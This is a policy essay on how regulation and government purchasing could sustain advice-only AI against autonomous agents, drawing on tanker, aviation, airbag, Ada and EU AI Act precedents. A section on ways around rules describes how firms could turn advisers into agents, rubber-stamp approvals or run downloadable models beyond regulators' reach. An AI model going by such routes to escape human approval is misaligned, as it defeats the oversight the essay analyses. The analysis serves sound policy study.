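A law can keep restricted-autonomy AI in business even where buyers would prefer an agent. If no firm may let an AI pay invoices unsupervised, a firm that keeps a clerk in charge of payments can't lose customers to a rival that charges less because it has no clerk. AI that only advises the clerk doesn't have to match the agent's price, because nobody can lawfully use the agent.

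### How a rule changes the buyer's choice

Regulators can restrict autonomous agents to different degrees. They can ban them, or allow them but require a person to approve their actions, monitor them or stand by to take over. They can also exempt less autonomous products from some of the testing and paperwork that agents need for approval.

Under a ban, the buyer in the hypothetical case only has to decide whether a reviewed AI is better than no AI, not whether a $10 review saves more than $10. Some buyers will choose no AI. The lawyer who could save at most $20 by checking an AI's opinion, for example, may keep writing opinions without AI.

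Rules that require a human role preserve the human step, but they don't necessarily protect companies selling advice-only AI. An agent with its approval setting locked on would satisfy most of these rules, so its maker could keep its customers. That may be enough for people who care about safety, provided the person approving the agent's actions really checks them.

A lighter approval requirement makes agents more expensive, and its effect depends on the size of the market. At a 5% error rate, the buyer who bears a fifth of the loss would choose review only if the agent cost at least $4 more per action. If an agent's maker has to spend $2 million a year on testing and licensing, that adds $20 per action over 100,000 actions, well above the $4 threshold, but only 20 cents over 10 million, which hardly affects the choice. Fixed compliance costs therefore protect advisers in small specialist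 markets. In large markets, they may mainly help the biggest agent makers by keeping smaller ones out.

### Double-hulled oil tankers

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tankers in US waters to have double hulls. A double hull puts a second steel wall between the cargo and the sea, so a ship can tear its outer wall on a rock without losing oil. Only 4% of the world's tanker fleet had one in 1990.

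The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) compared the costs of the two designs.

| Type of tanker | Single-hull price | Double-hull price | Extra building cost | Extra running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small product carrier | $30.5 million | $33.5 million | 10% | 13% |
| Aframax (medium) | $36.0 million | $42.0 million | 17% | 13% |
| Suezmax (large) | $44.0 million | $51.5 million | 17% | 11% |
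| Very large crude carrier | $70.0 million | $80.5 million | 15% | 5% |

Customers would not cover the difference. Shipbrokers told the Council's committee that charterers preferred a better ship at the same rate, but would not confirm that anyone paid more for one. A study of 14,000 charters found higher rates for some double-hulled ships, mostly on voyages to the United States, but these premiums did not cover the cost of building new ones. Much of the damage from a spill falls on fishermen and coastal towns, so an oil trader had little reason to pay extra to prevent it. The seller of an AI adviser faces the same problem when λ, the buyer's share of the loss, is small.

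The law made the premium unnecessary. New tankers needed double hulls from 1994, and the oldest single-hulled ships began to lose access to US ports from 1995. The Act barred single-hulled tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more from 2010, and gave ships with a double bottom or double sides until 2015 at the latest. The National Research Council estimated the extra cost of replacing and running the world fleet of about 3,000 tankers at roughly $30 billion over 20 years. This was about 10 cents a barrel, or between 0.5% and 1% of the delivered cost of oil. Shipowners could pass on such a small increase once their competitors faced it too.

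Congress could refuse entry to single-hulled tankers but could not order foreign owners to scrap them, so owners could still use them on other routes. International rules under the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships ended most of that use by requiring owners to retire single-hulled tankers by the age of 30. After large spills off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, governments brought the final deadline for most single-hulled tankers forward to 2010.

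The Act also had a loophole that, until 2015, let single-hulled ships unload at a deepwater port or transfer their oil to smaller vessels offshore. According to the committee, this loophole, combined with a loading method that extended a ship's permitted life under the international rules, "virtually nullified" the US age limit for the largest tankers.

Less oil spilled from vessels into US waters between 1991 and 1995 than in earlier five-year periods, but double hulls cannot explain the drop, because the first compulsory retirements of single-hull vessels came only in 1995. The committee pointed to better inspections and owners' fear of the increased liability under the Act. But in accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for tank barges.

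The rule required a second hull, and naval architects found cheap ways to provide one. Some ships that met the rule therefore gave much less protection than Congress intended. Double-hulled tankers whose cargo tanks ran the full width of the ship would spill about twice as much oil on average as those with divided tanks, and more than half of the double-hulled tankers below 160,000 tons had undivided tanks. Four of the 19 double-hull designs that the committee analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading.

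### The second pilot

Airliners are much closer to the AI case, because regulation requires people whom automation might replace. Automation already handles most of cruise flight. The aviation magazine FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots' hands hovered over the controls. EU rules still require two pilots on every commercial turbojet and on any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

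Aircraft manufacturers have asked regulators to relax the two-pilot requirement. Their proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, would let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Some airlines back the idea, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The federation joined the pilot unions' campaign against it in December 2026. The unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but the regulator's evidence so far supports them.

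The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flights with two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combined interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They found several things that the second pilot does better than current equipment.

A pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and can pick up subtle signs such as odd remarks or a change in skin colour. Sensors were less accurate. Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Waking a second pilot is much worse than having one already at the controls,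 since grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. A pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since healthy pilots go about every two hours and a solo stretch would last two to two and a half hours.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. It left open the possibility of single-pilot flying in a future "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, but only after the technology has proved its benefit on two-pilot flights. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems, so the study cannot show that those systems would fail. Under this rule, however, the manufacturers have to prove that one pilot is enough, whereas in the market for AI agents the burden of proof usually falls on companies selling products that require human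 approval.

The pressure on the two-pilot rule may also be weaker than the campaign suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic gain from single-pilot cruising unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of that.

### What made the two rules enforceable

An inspector can see whether a tanker has a second hull, and that doesn't change during the ship's life. The ship must also come to a port to deliver its oil. An inspector can count pilots just as easily, and each pilot can lose their licence for breaking the rule. Pilots, cabin crew and their unions would quickly report an airline that flew with only one pilot.

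A softer version of the pilot rule was much harder to police. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone. The FAA could have checked a two-pilot rule by looking into the cockpit, but the exemptions depended on the quality of training courses. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew them in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance". A summary published with the article adds that 13 of 14 training providers had their exemptions denied or rescinded, that investigators found falsified records, and that single-pilot Citations had twice the accident rate of those with two pilots. People who fly their own jets may differ from professional crews in other ways too, so the missing second pilot may not explain the whole difference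 in accident rates. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business-aviation groups question the decision and have asked for the underlying data.

Both rules also cost little relative to the price of what customers were buying. If a second pilot costs an airline $200 an hour and the aeroplane carries 160 passengers, each passenger pays $1.25 an hour for the extra safety. Human approval of an AI's work can cost far more relative to the task. If an agent processes an invoice for 50 cents and a clerk's approval adds $2, the rule makes the job five times as expensive. A firm that can save four-fifths of a cost by cheating has a much stronger incentive to cheat than an oil trader who can save 1%.

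### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems across many industries. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

These powers give people much less control than a requirement for human approval would. The Act requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. In other high-risk uses, an agent that makes most decisions alone could comply if a trained person monitored it and could overrule it. Even a level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale has an activity log and an off-switch.

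The high-risk category also leaves out most office work. It covers uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company could let an agent pay all its suppliers without triggering Article 14.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category by a system's intended purpose, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) stresses that having a human in the loop does not exempt a system. Software that evaluates job applicants is high-risk whether a manager makes the final choice or the software sends out the rejections. The maker of an advisory tool therefore pays for most of the same documentation and testing as the maker of an agent.

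Sellers of very modest tools do get an advantage. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk and does one of the following:

- carries out a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

Software that removes duplicate job applications might qualify for an exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not. The law firm Freshfields says the degree of human involvement can help a maker show that its system is merely preparatory. But the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that they do not apply to a component of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the system's joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. An exempt document sorter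 could therefore lose its exemption if a customer connects it to an agent.

The oversight duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them through an amending law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports the law's publication on 24 July. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that makers can follow to show compliance. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

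The 16-month postponement is long given how quickly the technology is changing. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks agents could complete would be about 20 times longer in December 2027 than in August 2026. Firms will also have had that time to build their procedures around agents, and removing an agent that a department depends on is harder than never installing it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticizes the delay for a different reason, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the problem without fixing it.

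### Clinical software and prescribing in the United States

American law comes closer to favouring less autonomous AI. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must support a health professional's decision, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on the software. An AI that ordered the treatment itself would not qualify for the exemption.

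The exemption gives advisers a cost advantage. The autonomous eye-screening system described earlier had to meet targets agreed with the regulator in a trial of 900 patients. An adviser that qualifies for the exemption can earn money while the maker of an autonomous rival is still recruiting for its trial, and a start-up with 18 months of cash may run out before it can sell an autonomous system.

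The exemption is narrower than its purpose might suggest. A program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is a device even if a radiologist reads every image, and so is a program that gives similar advice directly to patients. The legal test also concerns what a doctor is able to review, so the maker keeps its exemption even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons. The exemption's advantage is greatest when products first reach the market, because once an autonomous rival has cleared its review, its maker can spread the cost of that review over every later sale.

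State law protects doctors more directly, by reserving most prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah has started to lift that protection. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

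Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI therefore moves from human approval to near-autonomy within a few hundred patients.

If the physician finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 clean cases, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may well be low enough to end review for acne cream. If an error there costs $100, a $10 review that catches 60% of errors saves money only if the error rate is above 17%. For a drug where an error costs $10,000, the break-even rate is about 0.17%, and the state would need roughly 1,800 error-free cases to be confident that review was no longer worthwhile. Applying the acne schedule to blood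 thinners would end the physician's review too early.

Utah's pilots give restricted products very little protection. The company in a pilot pays for physicians' time at the start, but the pilot is designed to reduce that cost. A rival that kept a doctor on every prescription would soon cost more, and the pilot company would be advertising a safety record that the state had helped to produce.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

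The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

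A ban aimed at intelligence need not favour restricted-autonomy AI, because an adviser and an agent can run on the same model. The invoice agent can still compete if that model is legal, and the adviser may lose the model too if it has a forbidden trait. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If that is right, the bill would remove many advisers along with the agents.

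A pause on development might also stop LawZero from training Scientist AI, while existing agents stayed on the market. To help the non-agentic approach, Congress would have to restrict autonomy specifically, or exempt systems that have no goals and cannot act. Until it does, the bill gives companies that sell AI advisers no advantage they could show an investor.

### Ways around a rule

A user can change an agent's approval threshold in seconds, whereas a tanker with a double hull will still have one at its next inspection. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would be slow to issue and might not stay valid for long. Inspectors would do better to examine what the system did. For example, if an invoice department must record who approved each payment, an inspector can check the approvals for a sample of 50.

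Few firms could pass such an inspection today. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably ensure every consequential action is traceable to a person, stays within what that person delegated and can be contested afterwards. The paper recommends checking permission when an agent calls a tool, and recording the result.

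The same study explains why people could get around a rule aimed only at sellers. A language model produces text, including structured requests such as an instruction to pay a certain account, and other software carries out those requests. An adviser becomes an agent when somebody adds that software. A programmer could write a basic version for the invoice adviser in an afternoon, and many of the parts are already available. One survey that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share taking actions instead of just retrieving information.

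A rule therefore has to bind the firm that uses the AI as well as the company that sells it. The EU AI Act partly does this, because a firm that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of the system's maker. But the regulator still has to find out, which is difficult when nobody outside the accounts department can see an extra script.

Firms can also comply with a law that requires human approval without reviewing carefully, because reviewers with approval fatigue can stop paying attention. A clerk who approves 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. The firm then bears most of h, the review cost, but gets little of the protection, much like the owners of double-hulled tankers with undivided tanks. A better rule would be based on d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Airport X-ray machines already show security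 staff fake images of weapons to test whether they notice, and a regulator could require firms to plant false invoices in the same way. A firm whose clerks missed most of the false invoices would have to slow down its reviews or hire more clerks.

Pilots have a stronger reason than clerks to pay attention, because their own safety is at stake. They also do some of the flying, while a clerk may spend all day only giving approvals.

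Foreign and downloadable models are harder to control than foreign tankers. A firm can download a model and run it on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. In November 2026 The Record described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which found that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese downloadable models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report shows how readily firms change suppliers, although these companies were not evading an autonomy rule.

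Falling computing costs will make regulation easier to evade. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10 million today would cost about $10,000 in five years. A regulator that can now watch a handful of companies with large data centres would then have to watch almost anyone with $10,000 to spend. The paper also expects suppliers of today's AI abilities to become interchangeable, so a ban on one country's products would lead users to switch to another's.

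The nearest equivalent to a port is the place where an AI's decision takes effect. A pharmacy can refuse a prescription that no licensed prescriber has authorised. A bank could refuse large payments unless a named person had confirmed them, whichever model prepared them and wherever it ran. Banks and pharmacies hold licences they don't want to lose, and there are far fewer of them than AI users. This kind of control suits money, medicines and aircraft. It would do little about an agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a company's own systems, where no outsider has to accept the result.

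Even a well-enforced rule can send work abroad. If European firms had to pay $2.50 to process an invoice that a firm elsewhere could process for 50 cents, some would outsource the job. To prevent this, the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but the authorities would have trouble tracing that output. Tanker owners could similarly avoid national rules by taking their ships elsewhere until governments agreed on international rules, and no comparable agreement exists for AI autonomy.

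### What such rules give up

The objection to such regulation is that autonomy is useful and forbidding it may do more harm than good. Sytsma's simulations suggest that an economy limited to AI tools could end up far smaller than one with agents. Some of the harm would be to safety. A law requiring a driver in every robotaxi would raise fares and push some passengers back into cars that are more dangerous, according to Waymo's figures. A rule that protects the dermatologist's role also doesn't help a patient in rural Utah who can't get a dermatology appointment.

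Rules also tend to outlast the evidence for them. A law requiring review, passed when agents made many errors, would still be in force after agents had improved too much for review to be worth its cost. By then, reviewers, unions and sellers of approval software would all have a stake in keeping it.

Defenders can reply that a rule need not cover every action. Suppose an economy's agents take 100 million actions a year. Reviewing an action costs $10 and prevents $100 of expected harm if it is one of the 2 million high-risk actions, but only $1 otherwise. Requiring review of every action would cost $1 billion and prevent $298 million of harm. Requiring it only for the high-risk actions would cost $20 million and prevent $200 million. The narrow rule prevents about two-thirds as much harm for a fiftieth of the cost, which is a strong argument for the EU's approach of sorting uses by risk, even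 if one disagrees with its particular list.

Regulators can also relax the rule as evidence accumulates. EASA would consider allowing fewer pilots if new cockpit technology were first proven on two-pilot flights, and Utah relaxes physician review after a set number of patients. Both avoid basing a permanent rule on today's error rates, though EASA's condition is much more demanding than Utah's.

Narrow, temporary rules are easier to justify, but they leave restricted-autonomy AI with a niche that may shrink every year. They are also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. The loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues might begin with an agent doing research inside an AI company, a use that is not on the EU's high-risk list. Legislators could add it, but they would then be restricting agents where developers expect to gain the most from them and where outside inspectors would find it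 hardest to see what the agents are doing.

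## Government purchasing that guarantees a market

A government can also keep restricted-autonomy AI in business by buying it. Private firms would remain free to use agents, and the government would have to police AI use only in its own offices.

### What a large order does

Suppose a company must spend $20 million to build and certify an AI invoice adviser, which then costs 10 cents per invoice to run. If private customers send it 10 million invoices, the company has to charge $2.10 for each to break even. A government order for another 90 million invoices lowers the break-even price to 30 cents, and some firms that refused the adviser at $2.10 may now want it.

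A large order also produces evidence about rare disasters. One firm learns little from a year without one. If 5,000 public offices used the system for a year, they could expect about 50 disasters at an annual risk of 1 in 100 per office and about five at 1 in 1,000, so other buyers would soon know which risk they were taking.

Finally, a public buyer's specification can change what other customers buy. A carmaker that has redesigned a steering wheel for the government may find it cheaper to fit the same wheel to every car than to run two production lines. Software makers have less reason to do this, because they can make the approval step mandatory for public customers and optional for others at almost no extra cost.

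These effects are usually large only if the government accounts for a large share of the product's sales. It must also commit for long enough that the seller can recover its investment, and make its own departments follow the rule. Even an agency that considers harm to outsiders when it buys helps the seller only if its staff buy the product with review and leave the review switched on.

### Airbags in government Fords

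General Motors offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In 1982 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys vehicles for US federal agencies, began pressing carmakers to improve the safety of its fleet. General Motors opposed the airbag specification, and only Ford bid.

GSA and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, bought 5,000 1985 Ford Tempo sedans with driver airbags. NHTSA also supported fitting airbags to 539 state police vehicles, and the Defense Department bought 300 Tempos of its own. In April 1987 GSA ordered another 1,500 under a contract that the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) put at $12 million, or $8,000 a car.

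These were tiny quantities. Americans bought about 11 million new cars in 1985, so the first order covered fewer than one in 2,000. If Ford had needed $20 million of new engineering, it would have had to recover $4,000 on each of the 5,000 cars, half the price of the car. But Ford could reuse earlier work. *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, a technical paper on the design, traces several key components to an experimental programme from 1981. Ford also offered the airbag to commercial fleets, and several insurance companies bought Tempos to encourage the technology.

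The order mainly produced a safety record. The airbags in the government-supported fleets deployed in 167 crashes, and NHTSA knew of none that had failed to work as designed. Two more airbags inflated without a crash, but nobody was hurt. With no failures in 167 crashes, the true failure rate could still have been nearly 2%, but carmakers and insurers no longer had to rely on laboratory tests. The purchase was partly meant to produce this evidence. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a review by Congress's auditors, found that NHTSA had the authority to treat the purchase as research and to encourage other fleet owners to order airbags.

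The order can't be credited with putting airbags in every car. On 11 July 1984, before the 1985 Tempos entered service, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed a rule requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989. *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (Automotive Fleet, 2004) reports the government's estimate of lives saved since that rule. Carmakers, including Ford as it prepared its bid, could already expect such a rule, because the Supreme Court had found in 1983 that the government acted unlawfully when it dropped an earlier version.

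The order may have affected how carmakers complied with Dole's rule, which let them fit automatic belts instead of airbags. The belts were cheaper, and many carmakers chose them. But Ford now had a working airbag on sale, and in 1988 Chrysler announced it would make driver's airbags standard on its American-built cars. Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags until 1991, and that law took full effect for cars in the 1998 model year. The fleet record probably made it easier for carmakers to choose airbags before then, though nobody can know how many would have done so anyway.

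An agency could do the same for a guardrail such as Scientist AI, which needs a track record in real use more than high sales. But airbags protect the people who pay for them, so private buyers had a selfish reason to want them once they knew airbags worked. If an AI product mostly prevents harm to outsiders, private firms may still buy an agent instead, even if the product has an excellent public record on safety.

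### The Ada mandate

The Defense Department was a far bigger customer for software than GSA was for cars. In the 1970s it created the programming language Ada as a common standard for software in weapons and other critical equipment. Ada's strict rules let the compiler reject many mistakes before a program runs. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the department required Ada for new software from 1987, partly to push its programmes to adopt better engineering practices. Congress put a similar requirement into law for 1991, with an exception where Ada wasn't cost-effective.

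Programme managers found ways around the Ada mandate. They could apply for waivers. In 1994 the department also told them to buy ready-made commercial software whenever it met their needs, and little of that software was written in Ada. A critic's forum post, *Paige's How To Get An Automatic Ada Waiver memo*, complained that officials trying to reconcile the two policies had created a perfect way to get out of the mandate. The post is hostile, but its reasoning is sound, because a manager who preferred another language now had an official reason to buy a product that used it.

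The department asked the National Research Council to review the policy. A press release that Software Engineering News circulated describes the mandate as unevenly implemented and a source of many conflicts. The department could order its contractors to write in Ada but could not make universities teach it or start-ups use it, and commercial software had meanwhile grown rapidly without it. This hurt Ada in the department's own projects too, since a language is more useful when more programmers know it and more companies make tools for it.

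Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) reported that in November 1996 the Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement only for weapons and other warfighting software. The Council also proposed spending $15 million a year to maintain the language and its tools. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, planned to scrap the mandate entirely, and the department dropped it in 1997. Keller, writing in the trade press, quotes a software executive who thought this might help Ada, since many engineers disliked the language because they had been forced to use it.

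By then Ada had become what National Academies Press calls a niche solution for safety-critical systems, mainly in defence. It is still used there and has spread to related fields. Engineers wrote much of the Boeing 777's flight software in Ada, and Britain's air traffic controllers use a system written in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for mathematical proof. In these markets a failure can kill hundreds of people, the maker has to satisfy a safety authority, and the software stays in use for decades, so a strict language is worth its cost to the buyer. The mandate gave people time to develop Ada compilers and gain experience with the language, but Ada did not keep a share of the ordinary market once contractors could choose.

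Restricted-autonomy AI could follow the same course. A public mandate might fund good tools and training, and hospitals and railways might keep buying the systems after it ended. But agents already have a growing supply of connectors, trained staff and business procedures, as commercial languages did in the 1980s. A mandate that left managers free to buy ready-made agents would probably fail as Ada's did.

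### A secure kernel with too few customers

In 1983 the US government published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Ratings ranged from D to A1, the highest. To earn an A1, a maker had to specify the system's design mathematically and prove that the design enforced its security rules. Officials hoped that published ratings would lead manufacturers to build secure products for the government and then sell them to everyone else.

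Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, aimed for an A1 rating with a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Users with different security clearances could share a machine without reaching each other's data, and could keep their existing operating systems and applications with few changes. LawZero's guardrail would likewise put a carefully verified component around an ordinary AI agent.

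Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, when it was close to becoming a product. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012), co-written by Steve Lipner, who had led the project, covers the kernel's design and cancellation. The kernel's builders have mainly blamed weak demand. Digital did not expect enough sales to justify the cost of finishing and supporting the system. Verification had slowed development, so the kernel lacked features customers had come to expect, such as Ethernet networking. US export controls on high-security systems would also have limited sales abroad.

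The government's purchasing policy supports the builders' account, although they have an interest in blaming the market instead of their product. A 1987 national policy required agencies to reach level C2, four grades below A1, within five years. Ordinary operating systems could meet that level with modest changes. The government had defined A1 as its highest security level but required its departments to buy something much weaker, so few officials had a reason to pay more or give up features for an A1 system.

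Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates could have the same problem. If a government publishes five levels of autonomy but lets its departments buy agents at any level, a company that pays for the strictest certificate may find that no department needs it. Long verification is also riskier now than in the 1980s, because a guardrail that takes three years to verify would have to supervise agents that did not exist when the verification began.

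### What public buyers now ask of AI

US federal rules require human oversight for some uses of AI, but they don't favour products that can't act. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, requires appropriate human oversight when agencies use AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety. A supervised agent may comply, as under the EU AI Act.

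GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 might have made restricted products harder to sell. It required AI systems to let officials oversee them, for example by summarising their intermediate reasoning steps, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). But it also gave the government an irrevocable licence to use each system for any lawful purpose, which Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause Major Changes for AI Procurement* warned would override sellers' safety policies. The draft also barred systems from refusing to produce outputs because of their makers' discretionary policies, so a company whose AI adviser refused to draft payment instructions without a named approver might have broken its contract.

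Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that GSA removed both provisions in June. The new licence covers only the purposes in the contract and the features the company already sells commercially. A company selling AI that only gives advice would therefore not have to add a payment button for the government. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as a proposal open for public comment. The revision removes an obstacle to selling restricted-autonomy AI but gives agencies no reason to choose it.

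European guidance is similar. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025, include terms on human oversight. The British government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. A public body could follow either document and still buy an agent.

None of these rules bars agents as a class. Public bodies have banned particular AI products, but usually for other reasons. In February 2025, Australia removed products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from government devices because of security concerns. A year later, US agencies cut off access to Anthropic's Claude on the president's orders. The cutoff applied whether staff were using Claude as an agent or to summarise documents.

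### The dispute over autonomous weapons

That order followed a dispute about how far a seller may limit the military's use of AI. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

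In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

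Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage.

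The department has a serious argument. Elected governments are responsible for military decisions, and a commander may not want to depend on software whose maker has reserved some of those decisions for itself. The appeals court majority accepted that overly constrained models might stop working during an operation. But the restriction was a promise in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

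Two federal courts have reached different conclusions, partly because Hegseth used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the designation under one law, and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules that the designation before it and the wider bans were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements |
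| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

The September ruling left Anthropic excluded from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

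Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not create a market for restricted AI. The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, stressed that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. She objected to penalties that went far beyond buying from someone else. The department could therefore lose in both courts and still refuse any product with limits on its use.

The case is an imperfect test of demand for less autonomous AI. Anthropic sells agents and was resisting one dangerous use of them. It was not offering the military a system that could only advise. The dispute was also about surveillance and public criticism. Still, the limit on autonomous weapons was about as narrow as such a limit can be, and the military had been satisfied using Anthropic's AI for two years under terms that included it. A company with stricter limits would have even more reason to worry about selling to this department.

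The penalty also affected Anthropic's business outside the contract. The company told the San Francisco court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although the defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later listed the Pentagon among the risks in its share-offering documents. The revenue estimate is Anthropic's own, made to persuade a judge, and the courts blocked many of the measures before they took full effect. But other sellers can see that a government may have great power over their private sales even if it is only a modest customer.

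### How much public demand there is

GSA's airbag order worked even though it was small because Ford had already done much of the engineering. Training a new frontier model costs much more. The table compares some public commitments with private spending, without adjusting for inflation.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| GSA's second airbag order (1987) | $12 million |
| Proposed support for Ada (1997) | $15 million a year |
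| Anthropic's defence agreement (2025) | Up to $100 million a year |
| The same agreement with four AI companies (2025) | Up to $400 million a year |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (2025) | About $400 billion |

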